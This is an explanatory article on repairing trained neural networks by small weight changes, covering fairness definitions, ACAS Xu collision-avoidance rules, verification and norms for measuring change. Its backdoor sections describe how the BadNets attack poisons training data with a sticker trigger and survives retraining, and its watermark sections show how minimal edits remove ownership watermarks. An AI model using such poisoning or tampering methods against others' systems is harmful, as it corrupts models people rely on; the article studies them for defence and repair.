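# Repairing trained neural networks with small weight changes: fairness, backdoors and safety properties

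## What repairing a trained network means

Neural network repair means correcting a fault in a trained network by changing some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The fault may be a bias against one group of people, a hidden trigger that an attacker planted, or an answer that breaks a safety rule. Whoever repairs the network starts from a property, a statement of which outputs are acceptable, and looks for a small weight change that makes the property hold without changing the network's other behaviour. Much of the field's vocabulary and many of its researchers come from work on debugging ordinary programs. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 methods just for correcting wrong predictions, 72% of which appeared at software engineering or formal methods venues.

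### How a network computes

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. This function is usually ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The input layer holds the input data, such as a person's age or the brightness of a pixel, and the output layer holds a score for each possible answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed.

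*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every input. If the right output for 3 were 6, doubling the weight between the ReLU(x) neuron and the output would correct it. This would also change the output for 1 to 2 and the output for 100 to 200, because the same weight applies to every positive input. Outputs for negative inputs would stay the same, since the ReLU(x) neuron is at zero for all of them.

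A linear region is a set of inputs on which the same ReLU neurons are active. Within it, the whole network acts as one linear function. The example has two regions, and the weight change altered the function in one of them. A weight change can also move the borders between regions, as *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) shows with three neurons. For inputs from 0 to 2, the network computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), so the output falls from 0 to −1 and then stays flat. Changing one weight from 1 to 2 turns the last term into ReLU(2x − 1). The output at x = 1.5 rises from −1 to 0.5. But the neuron now switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the output at x = 0.75, where this neuron used to be inactive, also changes, from −0.75 to −0.25. With thousands of neurons these shifts accumulate, and finding a weight change that provably corrects even a short list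 of inputs is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

### Three faulty networks

An unfair network can be accurate by the usual measures. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often women and men received the favourable prediction. The rates differed by 1.30 percentage points, exceeding a 1-point limit that they chose for illustration and consider probably too strict for real use. This unfairness lies in the difference between the groups' rates and can't be found in any single prediction. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, address unfairness between individuals, where two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age,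 get different predictions.

The traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made one by adding pictures of stop signs with a small sticker, labelled as speed limits, to the training data. The trained network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered pictures, so tests on clean pictures would have given a buyer little reason to suspect a backdoor. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

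ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers scored the possible manoeuvres in millions of encounters to find the best one, and stored the scores in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes how small networks can replace this table, which is too large for current avionics. The version that Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks, which total less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers about the encounter (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", a network should either repeat that advice or give "clear of conflict", but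 Katz and colleagues found an input for which one network gives different advice.

These networks are prototypes, and the operational system uses the tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables on 92% to 99% of the states that need no manoeuvre, but on only 57% to 70% of those that do. A disagreement does not necessarily lead to a collision. A weak left turn in place of a strong one also counts as a disagreement, and in the 2018 paper's simulations the networks performed as well as the table. Still, the networks often differ from the tables in the states that matter most. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which is small enough for exact proofs, so they have become a standard test case for repair.

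### Why not train again

Retraining repeats the training procedure on the original data with corrected examples added. Fine-tuning continues training from the current weights on a smaller set of new examples. Repair in the narrow sense changes selected weights to meet a stated property, without retraining the network. The literature uses the term more loosely, and *PRUNE* (2025) counts retraining, fine-tuning, weight modification and the addition of small patch networks as kinds of repair. The distinction between repair and training is also unclear in practice, because some methods select a few neurons and then adjust them with the same gradient steps that training uses.

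A filter intercepts bad inputs or outputs without changing the network's weights. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one for simplified relatives of ACAS Xu. Their network reproduces at least 97% of the table of correct answers, and a compact lookup table overrides the network wherever it is known to be wrong, so together they are correct at every grid point in the full table. This works because the complete set of correct answers is already known. No such set exists for incomes or street photographs, and a filter against stickered stop signs would have to recognise a trigger that only the attacker knows.

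The most obvious argument for repair is that it can take less time than retraining. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that training SqueezeNet, an image classifier with only 727,626 weights, takes days or weeks. Not all repair methods are fast, though. In You and colleagues' comparison of 16 methods, those that work on single layers took between 13 seconds and about four minutes in the cases where they ran, but one method that adjusts individual neurons took 144 hours on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and a retraining method took 12 hours.

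The training data are often unavailable. They may be private or lost, a privacy rule may have required their deletion, or the network may have come from another company. The ACAS Xu training data are unavailable, so Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, sampled random inputs and used the original network's scores as the reference. This is a sensible substitute, but it also preserves any undiscovered errors in the original network.

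Retraining also does not guarantee that the fault is gone, as Sun and colleagues stress. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network on clean pictures to recognise Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. A network that had never had a backdoor, retrained in the same way, dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The neurons that react to the trigger were in the earlier layers, which the retraining had left unchanged. Leaving those layers unchanged is common practice when adapting a network to a new task, but it is a weaker test than deliberately trying to remove the backdoor by retraining every layer.

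The last argument is that retraining introduces new faults, and the evidence for this is mixed. On average in You and colleagues' experiments, the retraining and fine-tuning methods turned correct predictions wrong on 1.94% of test inputs, against 1.72% for neuron-level methods and 0.94% for layer-level ones. But they also corrected 14.82% of the errors, against 7.32% and 5.99%. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing overall accuracy, and 10 of those 11 used retraining or fine-tuning. The case for repair is therefore weak for the ordinary mistakes of an image classifier. The comparison left out fairness faults and backdoors, which are narrower targets, so its figures do not directly apply to them.

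### Four demands on a repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur give four criteria for a repair. It should correct every input in the repair set, which contains the inputs or regions given to the method. It should also correct similar faulty inputs outside that set, which is called generalization. It should leave the network's other behaviour unchanged; any loss of correct behaviour elsewhere is called drawdown. Finally, it should be computationally feasible.

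One of their experiments measures all four on the ACAS Xu network that breaks the "weak left" rule. The repair set was ten flat slices of the input space, each containing violations. They compared their method, which computes the smallest change to one layer that provably corrects the slices, with fine-tuning on points sampled from the same slices. They measured generalization on 5,466 faulty inputs from outside the repair set, and drawdown on the same number of inputs that the network already handled correctly.

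| | Smallest provable change | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled repair points still wrong (3 before) | 0 | 181 |
| Similar faulty inputs still wrong, of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Correct inputs broken, of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21 seconds | stopped after 78 minutes |

Fine-tuning generalized slightly better but did worse on everything else. In another of the paper's experiments, on handwritten digits obscured by fog, one setting of fine-tuning did better on both measures. It raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by 60 points and lowered accuracy on clear ones by 3.2, while the provable method, applied to the last layer, raised the first by 46 points and lowered the second by 5.9. With a higher learning rate, however, fine-tuning lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points. The provable method is useful mainly because it guarantees in advance that the network will get the inputs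 in the repair set right, and less because it does better on average.

### Testing and proof

Testing means running the network on sample inputs and counting the failures. Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but as Katz and colleagues point out, such testing cannot rule out a fault at some input between the samples. A verifier can rule out such faults. Boetius and colleagues define a verifier as a program that takes a network and a property and returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, an input that violates it. A falsifier only searches for counterexamples. It is faster, but failing to find one does not prove that the property holds. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time, but it can need a lot. Reluplex, the complete verifier of Katz and colleagues, ran for about 11 hours before it found the "weak left" counterexample,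 and on another property it never finished.

Incomplete verifiers save time by calculating with ranges that may be too wide. Ma and colleagues give an example with two hidden neurons, which receive x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂, where x₁ lies between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each neuron can reach 14, and the method allows for both doing so at once, which gives a lower bound of −1.8 on the output. But the first neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, and the true minimum output is −0.6. The network therefore satisfies a rule that the output must stay above −1, but the method cannot prove it. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large networks.

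### The order of the work

Sun and colleagues' repair of the income classifier follows the usual order. They first specify the property they want, a gap of at most one percentage point between women and men. They then choose a measure of how much the repair changes the network. They use the difference in accuracy between the old and new networks, while others use the change in the weights. Next, they rank the hidden neurons by how much each contributes to the gap and select the top 10% for repair. They find new weights for those neurons with a search that tries many candidates. Finally, they check the result. If the accuracy has fallen too far or the gap is still too wide, the program returns an error message instead of a repaired network.

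## Stating the property and how strongly it must hold

A property used in a repair must be precise enough for a program to check. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a form that suits many faults. A property consists of a box of inputs, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each input number, and a list of linear inequalities on the output scores. It holds if the scores for every input in the box satisfy every inequality. If the two limits are equal for every number, the box is a single point. This form works for a misread stop sign and for half of the ACAS Xu rules. It fits fairness less well, because fairness concerns two people or two groups at once.

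### Fairness between groups and between individuals

The group definition compares rates. In Sun and colleagues' version, Y is the prediction, F is a protected feature such as gender, and ξ is the largest acceptable gap. The network is fair if

|P(Y = l | F = a) − P(Y = l | F = b)| ≤ ξ

for every prediction l and every pair of groups a and b. P(Y = l | F = a) is the share of group a that receives prediction l. These shares depend on who is in the population, so the same network can meet the limit for one city's applicants and exceed it for another's.

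*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines a network f as individually fair if f(x) = f(x′) for any two people x and x′ who differ only in the protected attribute. Its example is a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience. There are 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs of a woman and an otherwise identical man. When the pair has a score of 1 and five years of experience, the network rejects both, which is fair under this definition whether or not the rejection is sensible. But it accepts the woman and rejects the man when they have the same score and three years of experience, and this one counterexample is enough to show that the network is unfair.

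Neither definition implies the other. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for a job. Sixty of the women have three years of experience and 40 have five, while 40 of the men have three years and 60 have five. Here are two possible rules:

| Rule | Women invited | Men invited | Decisions that would change with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite everyone with five years | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 of 200 |
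| Invite women with three years and men with five | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 200 of 200 |

The first rule is fair to individuals but leaves a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups. The second has no gap, yet every applicant would get the opposite decision if their gender were different. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) uses a similar construction, with half of each group at each of two points, to prove that equal group rates do not guarantee individual fairness.

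The individual definition goes back to a broader version in *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011). They start from a distance that measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and require that the two people's chances of each outcome differ by no more than that distance. They also show that if no distance exceeds 1, the largest possible gap between groups equals the earthmover distance between them, which is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the groups to match. In the hiring example, suppose the distance between three and five years of experience is 1 and gender doesn't affect the distance. Twenty percent of the women would have to move a distance of 1, so the largest gap is 20 points, the same gap the first rule produces. To close it, the employer would have to treat equally experienced women and men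 differently, or ignore experience.

Someone has to choose between the definitions before the repair starts. Dwork and colleagues consider equal rates insufficient, because a firm could interview men and women at equal rates but deliberately pick unqualified women to justify rejecting women later. But they say that agreeing on how to measure the distance between people is one of the hardest parts of their own approach. The simpler version, in which only the protected attribute may differ, needs no such distance. However, setting every weight on the gender input to zero makes a network individually fair in this sense, even if other inputs still reveal a person's gender.

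Real people are rarely identical in everything else, so Ma and colleagues (2026) also use a relaxed version. Two people count as similar if they differ in the protected attribute and every other attribute j differs by at most a small εⱼ. S(x) is the set of everyone similar to x. In their example, x is (4, 0). The first number is the protected attribute, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 8, and the second may vary by 1. An output of zero or more is a favourable decision. The network outputs 0.2 for x but −0.6 for (8, 1), which belongs to S(x), so the network is unfair to x.

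The relaxed version cannot hold for all inputs of a useful network if attributes vary continuously. Suppose it allows incomes to differ by $100. A woman with an income of $30,000 must then get the same decision as a man with $30,100, who must get the same decision as a woman with $30,200, and so on up to any income, so everyone gets the same decision. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, attribute this difficulty to the decision boundary, where there are always similar inputs on opposite sides. They therefore require equal decisions only if the network's confidence in at least one of the two decisions exceeds a threshold. Ma and colleagues (2026) instead apply the relaxed version only around the people in the repair set.

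A counterexample to individual fairness is a pair of inputs, so a verifier has to analyze two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLU neurons. Katz and colleagues used this method to check that similar inputs always give similar outputs, but succeeded only on small networks.

### Two standards for a backdoor

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, P(N(x) = t | x ∈ X), where N is the network, X is a set of inputs with the trigger and t is the attacker's chosen class. Sun and colleagues call a network backdoor-free if this rate is below a threshold. X should exclude inputs whose true class is t, since a network without a backdoor would also assign those to t.

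A low rate is a weaker result than it may seem. Imagine 100 stop signs with the attacker's sticker, 95 of which a network labels as speed limits. After a repair it labels one as a speed limit, 60 as yield signs and 39 as stop signs. The attack success rate has fallen from 95% to 1%, but the network still gets 61 of the 100 signs wrong. The stronger standard is that every triggered input must get its true class. For a stickered stop sign x₀, Ma and colleagues (2025) write this as

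f(x₀)_STOP − f(x₀)_j ≥ 0 for every other class j,

which is a list of linear inequalities at a single point. It requires the true label of each picture, whereas the attack success rate requires only the attacker's class.

Both standards assume a known trigger, or at least a good estimate of one. Deciding whether a network has any backdoor at all is harder. One input that breaks the rule is enough to refute robustness, but establishing a backdoor requires finding a trigger that works on every input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that if the trigger's values come from a finite list, this problem is one level above robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. Unless the hierarchy collapses, which few complexity theorists expect, no reasonable number of robustness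 checks can replace the search for triggers. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

### An aircraft rule as a box and inequalities

One of the ten ACAS Xu rules that Katz and colleagues formalized is that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice should be "strong right". They tested it on the network for the case where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are about to lose their vertical separation. The input box is:

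| Input | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (feet) | 250 | 400 |
| Direction of the other aircraft (radians) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Its heading relative to one's own (radians) | −3.1416 | −3.1366 |
| Own speed (feet per second) | 100 | 400 |
| Its speed (feet per second) | 0 | 400 |

In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory. The output condition is therefore that the score for "strong right" is no higher than each of the other four scores. That makes four linear inequalities, all of which must hold, and this is the kind of condition that a linear program can handle. (A linear program minimizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers can do exactly and efficiently.)

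The "weak left" rule is more difficult because either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" is acceptable. Suppose that the scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "strong left" are 1, 3 and 1.5, and that the two right turns score higher. The lowest score wins, so the advisory is "clear of conflict" and the rule holds. It also holds for scores of 3, 1 and 1.5, where "weak left" wins. But the average of the two sets of scores is 2, 2 and 1.5, so "strong left" wins and the rule is broken. If two points satisfy a list of linear inequalities, then so does their average, so no such list can express this rule. A solver could try both options for each input, but with n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations.

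Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided the choice by making the rule stricter. At each point, they required whichever of the two advisories the original network ranked higher. Any network that meets the stricter rule also meets the original rule, but the stricter rule excludes some acceptable repairs, possibly including smaller ones.

Five of the ten rules have an "or" in their output condition, though in most of them it is implicit. For example, "Clear of conflict must not be the best advisory" means that at least one of the other four advisories must have a lower score. An "or" in the input condition causes no trouble. The rule for distant aircraft on the left or on the right, for instance, splits into two input boxes that must both satisfy the same inequalities.

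A rule can be precise and still be wrong. Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks on the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advisory when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks broke the rule, but this was later found to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Enforcing the rule through repair would have changed those 35 networks unnecessarily.

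### From a lower failure rate to a proof for every input

The same property can be shown to hold with very different degrees of certainty. The weakest result is a low violation rate, meaning that the property fails on only a small share of sampled inputs. Sun and colleagues count a safety property as satisfied if this rate is below a threshold. A low rate is evidence that failures are rare among inputs drawn in the same way as the sample, but it does not show where the remaining failures are and is weak evidence about inputs chosen by an attacker. The evidence for group fairness usually comes from samples too. Group fairness concerns shares of a population, so it cannot be proved for a single input, and an exact proof would require an exact description of the population.

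A point guarantee is a proof that the repaired network is right on every input in a finite list. This is easy to check by running the network on the list, but finding weights that achieve it is the hard part. The guarantee doesn't cover any other inputs, even those that lie between two listed ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with straight lines from a clear picture of a handwritten digit to a foggy picture of the same digit, with gradually increasing fog. Fine-tuning could usually get all the sampled pictures on these lines right, but that didn't guarantee that the network was right on the pictures in between.

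A region guarantee rules out counterexamples throughout an infinite set of inputs, such as a line or a box. Its usefulness depends on the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur proved the "weak left" rule on ten two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional box. These slices contain infinitely many inputs but have zero volume in the box, so a randomly chosen encounter would almost certainly lie outside all of them. For fairness, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove that the decision is the same throughout S(x) for each person x in the repair set. Methods that correct only sampled pairs from S(x) can miss other pairs. Neither approach guarantees anything for people who are not similar to anyone in the repair set.

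Backdoors are hard to specify at this level, because the property has to state the right answer for a whole region of inputs, and nobody can write down a box that contains all pictures of stop signs with stickers on them and nothing else. By contrast, a box of slight brightness changes around one photograph of a stop sign is easy to write down, and it is safe to assume that every picture in it still shows a stop sign.

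The strongest result is a proof that the property holds over the whole input domain. Individual fairness in its full form requires this, and *Fairify* (2022) contrasts it with robustness, which concerns only inputs near a given one. A network that is fair over the whole domain is also fair around each person, but the reverse does not hold. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that global fairness is harder to verify because the proof has to cover the entire input space. According to Kim and colleagues, Fairify's method can handle networks of at most 100 neurons.

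Their own program can also give a partial answer. If it cannot decide the whole domain, it splits the domain and tries each part. In the hiring example, it first proves that the network is fair for interview scores of 4 and 5, which account for 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. It then proves fairness for a score of 3, which adds 20%. These are shares of possible applicants, and the real applicants may be concentrated in the part where it has not proved fairness.

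Even a proof for the whole domain depends on choosing the right property and on the accuracy of the verifier's arithmetic. Reluplex, for example, calculates with rounded numbers. Katz and colleagues built in checks that limit the rounding error, but they say these are not a guarantee.

Stronger guarantees also make the repair harder to compute. Verification involves searching for an input that violates the property, with the weights already known. Repair over a region requires finding weights that work for every input in it, so unknown weights multiply unknown neuron values and the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm's initial classification places such repairs in a second hierarchy, which deals with polynomial equations over the real numbers.

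### The network that always gives the same answer

A network that rejects every applicant satisfies both the group and individual definitions of fairness. The acceptance rate is zero in each group, so there is no gap, and changing someone's gender never changes the decision. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) proves this for group fairness, and Dwork and colleagues make the same observation about their individual definition. The same problem arises with backdoors and safety properties. A network that labels every picture a stop sign has an attack success rate of zero if the attacker wants pictures labeled as speed limit signs, and one that always outputs "clear of conflict" obeys the "weak left" rule.

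Requiring several properties together can rule out networks that give the same output for every input. One ACAS Xu network must give "strong right" for a near aircraft on the left and "clear of conflict" for a distant one, so its output cannot be constant. Adding more of the fairness definitions does not rule out a constant output, because none of them requires two people to get different decisions.

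A repair therefore needs a second condition, and there are several candidates. Dwork and colleagues look for the fair classifier with the lowest expected loss. Sun and colleagues define a repair as a network that has the property and whose predictions differ from the original's on as few inputs as possible. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) allows a violation of at most τ and a drop in accuracy on clean data of at most ε.

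The value of ε matters a great deal when one answer is much more common than the other. If only 5% of applicants are suitable, a network that rejects everyone is 95% accurate. If the original network was 96% accurate and ε allows a loss of two percentage points, rejecting everyone would count as a successful fairness repair. *Accurate Fairness* (2022) avoids this by including accuracy in the definition of individual fairness, so similar people must receive predictions that are correct as well as equal. But this requires the correct answer for each person, which is available for a labelled dataset but not for every possible applicant.

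## What counts as the smallest change

Most repair methods look for a small change because the network is already mostly right, and a small change seems less likely to disturb what works. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) gives this reason for minimizing the change in the weights. But there are several ways to measure a change, and the smallest repair by one measure can be large by another.

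### Measuring the change in the weights

The l0 norm is the number of weights that change. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. Goldberger and colleagues use a network small enough to compare them by hand. It has two hidden neurons with values h₁ and h₂, and its two output scores are h₁ − h₂ and −h₁ + h₂. The input (3, 4) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, so the scores are −2 and 2 and the network chooses the second label. Suppose the first label is right. Since h₁ is zero, only the two weights on h₂ matter, and here are two ways to change them:

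| Change to the weights on h₂ | l0 | l1 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 becomes 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 becomes 0, and 1 becomes 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each change makes the two scores equal, and a tiny further change would put the first label ahead. The first repair is the smallest by l0 and the second by l-infinity, while the two are the same size by l1. In both repaired networks, the first score minus the second is 2h₁ for every input. Since h₁ is never negative, the second label never scores higher than the first. The smallest repair of one input has made the classifier useless, and none of the three norms measures this.

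Many methods also restrict the change to one layer, mainly because this makes the calculation easier. *WARP* (2026), which repairs an inner layer of a transformer (the type of network behind language models), can also limit the rank of the change. A rank-one change to a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights is a column of 1,000 numbers multiplied by a row of 1,000 numbers. It may alter all million weights, giving it an l0 norm of one million, but 2,000 numbers describe it completely.

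### A small weight change with a large effect

In Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs misclassifies the input (9, 0). Changing a single weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects it, but makes the network misclassify another input that it used to get right. The printed numbers appear to contain two slips. The example works if one transposes the second weight matrix and takes the other input to be (100, 2) instead of (100, 20):

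| Input | Right label | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | first | 0.80 and 1.00 | 0.94 and 0.93 |
| (100, 2) | second | 16.68 and 18.31 | 18.68 and 17.31 |

The altered weight multiplies the first input number, so the change has a much larger effect when that number is 100 than when it is 9. It shifts the difference between the scores by 0.21 for the faulty input and by 3 for the correct one. Adding 0.21 to the constant in the first score would have done less harm, although that change is 21 times as large. With it, (9, 0) gets scores of 1.01 and 1.00, and (100, 2) keeps its correct label with scores of 16.89 and 18.31.

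A small change in a network's weights may not be a small change in the function it computes. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that in deep networks with random weights, a small change to an early layer can greatly alter the function, and that this sensitivity grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks may behave differently. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found that during training, distance in weights only sometimes reflects distance in function. Measured from one pass through the data to the next, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training.

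According to *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020), however, a product of the relative changes in the layers limits the relative change in the network's function. But even a moderate change in the scores can change a label. In the example of Majd and colleagues, the scores for (100, 2) moved by only about 9% of their size, and the label changed because the two scores were close.

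Conversely, a large weight change can have no effect. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the function the network computes. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves the stronger result that two networks can compute almost the same function even when all weights that produce one function are far from all weights that produce the other. A method that looks only for small weight changes can therefore miss repairs that would barely alter the network's behaviour.

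One can instead measure the change in the network's behaviour, as the largest difference between the old and new outputs over all inputs or as the loss of accuracy on a set of examples. Majd and colleagues minimize the squared error on sampled training inputs plus the largest weight change, while requiring the repaired network to satisfy the property on the sampled inputs that the property covers. Measuring behaviour on samples requires data, which may be unavailable, and gives little information about inputs unlike the samples. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual predictions change, as when a repair corrects ten predictions and breaks ten others.

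Judging the size of a repair without running the repaired network is risky. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to modify networks by editing their weights directly. The group of tasks with the most failures required it to undo the effects of further training on wrongly labelled photographs. In all 43 attempts, it chose the size of the repair by judgment without running the repaired network, and 31 attempts failed. In a later comparison of eight models, only the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved a repair task of this type.

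### Finding the smallest change with a verifier

If every weight may change, the output scores contain products of unknown weights inside ReLU functions, and minimizing the change becomes very difficult. Goldberger and colleagues avoid this by changing only one layer. For a fixed input, the layers before it produce fixed numbers, so the only unknowns are the changes to that layer's weights. They build a second network that takes these changes as input and outputs the repaired network's scores. A verifier can then check whether any changes between −δ and δ give the correct label the highest score. A binary search over δ finds the smallest change, to within a small tolerance.

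Repairing a network on several faulty inputs requires several copies of the network, which makes the search much slower. The search is easiest when only the output layer changes, since no ReLU follows it. The problem is then a linear program if the change is measured with the l-infinity norm. Sotoudeh and Thakur later used a linear program to minimize the l1 norm too, which Goldberger and colleagues had believed was impossible. Ma and colleagues (2026) use the l1 norm to measure changes to the last layer in fairness repair.

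The method's first use was to test watermarks. A watermark is a secret input for which the vendor has trained the network to give an odd answer, so that the vendor can later prove ownership. The smallest change that removes it shows how well it withstands tampering. Goldberger and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 watermarks and computed the smallest changes to the 1,500 weights of its output layer:

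| Watermarks removed | Norm minimized | Average size | Average accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 | 97% |
| 1 | l-infinity | 0.34 | 87% (86–88%) |
| 1 | l1 | 27.95 | 94% (56–97%) |
| 5 | l-infinity | 0.79 | 59% (47–80%) |
| 5 | l1 | 118.09 | 86% (51–97%) |
| 100 | l-infinity | 2.18 | 5% |

The two norms lead to very different repairs. For one of the watermarks, the smallest l1 change altered a single weight by about 35, whereas the smallest l-infinity change altered almost all the weights by no more than about 0.32. The l1 repairs preserved more accuracy on average, but the worst of them reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points to remove a single watermark. The accuracy loss from l-infinity repairs was more predictable but usually larger. Computing the l1 repairs was also too slow for more than five watermarks.

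The watermarks were connected. In one run, an l1 change meant to remove five of them removed 80, without a significant loss of accuracy. This is bad for a vendor who relies on the watermarks, but in a repair the same effect would count as good generalization.

The second use was to repair an ACAS Xu network that broke a rule requiring a weak turn or no turn. The program found the smallest change that corrected all known counterexamples, then ran a verifier on the result. If the verifier found a new counterexample, the program added it to the others and started again from the original network. The first two rounds each changed one weight, by about 0.002 and 0.003, and the third changed two. Goldberger and colleagues stopped the program after several days, while it was still verifying the third repair, so they had a network that was right on the known counterexamples but no proof that it obeyed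 the rule.

### Why stronger demands never make the repair smaller

In the watermark experiment, removing more watermarks took larger changes on average, for a general reason. Let C be a list of requirements, and let D be C with more requirements added.

1. Every weight change that satisfies D also satisfies C.
2. The changes that satisfy D are therefore a subset of those that satisfy C.
3. The smallest member of a subset cannot be smaller than the smallest member of the whole set.

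There may also be no change that satisfies D, in which case there is no repair. The proof works for any measure of size, including the change in the network's function and the loss of accuracy.

A model from *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* illustrates this with one neuron. It has no activation function, and its output for the input x is θ − x. Suppose that θ is 0 and that the output must not be negative. Then θ has to be at least as large as every x in the repair set:

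| Inputs that must be right | Smallest change to θ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 |
| every number from 0 to 1 | 1 |

Extending the guarantee from the two points 0 and 0.5 to the whole interval doubles the change. Once the list includes 1, the hardest input, covering the rest of the interval requires no further change. This also explains a result that Boetius and colleagues prove for loops like the one in the ACAS Xu experiment. The smallest repair for a list of counterexamples is never larger than the smallest repair for the whole region. So if a verifier confirms that the smallest repair for the list works for the whole region, it is also the smallest repair for the region. It is not known whether such a loop always stops for neural networks, even when the inputs lie in a bounded box.

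*WARP* also requires a chosen set of other inputs to keep their predictions. This limits side effects, but it can increase the smallest possible weight change and never reduces it. In the example of Majd and colleagues, requiring (100, 2) to keep its label rules out the change of 0.01.

A limit on which weights may change works the same way. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) compares repairing a full layer of 64 neurons with repairing ten randomly chosen ones. The full repair took six hours and reached a cost of 40.29, while one of the partial repairs reached 42.99 in 30 minutes. Some random choices of neurons allowed no repair. A 7% higher cost may be acceptable for a repair that takes a twelfth of the time, but only if the chosen neurons make a repair possible.

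Minimizing the number of changed weights is harder because it requires searching through combinations of weights. A layer of 1,500 weights has about 1.1 million pairs and 561 million triples. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a greedy search that tries small combinations first and skips any larger combination containing one that failed. This saves a lot of time but can miss repairs, since changing two weights together may repair the network even if changing either one alone does not.

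### Changing several layers at once

By the same argument, allowing changes in more layers can never make the smallest repair larger. Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example where it makes the repair slightly smaller. Their network produces scores of 11 and −11 for the input 1, and the second score should exceed the first by at least 0.1. The smallest repair to a single layer changes an output weight from 1 to −1.21, which has an l1 norm of 2.21. Changing two layers reduces the norm to 2.11, with an early weight going from 0.01 to 0 and an output weight from −1 to 1.1.

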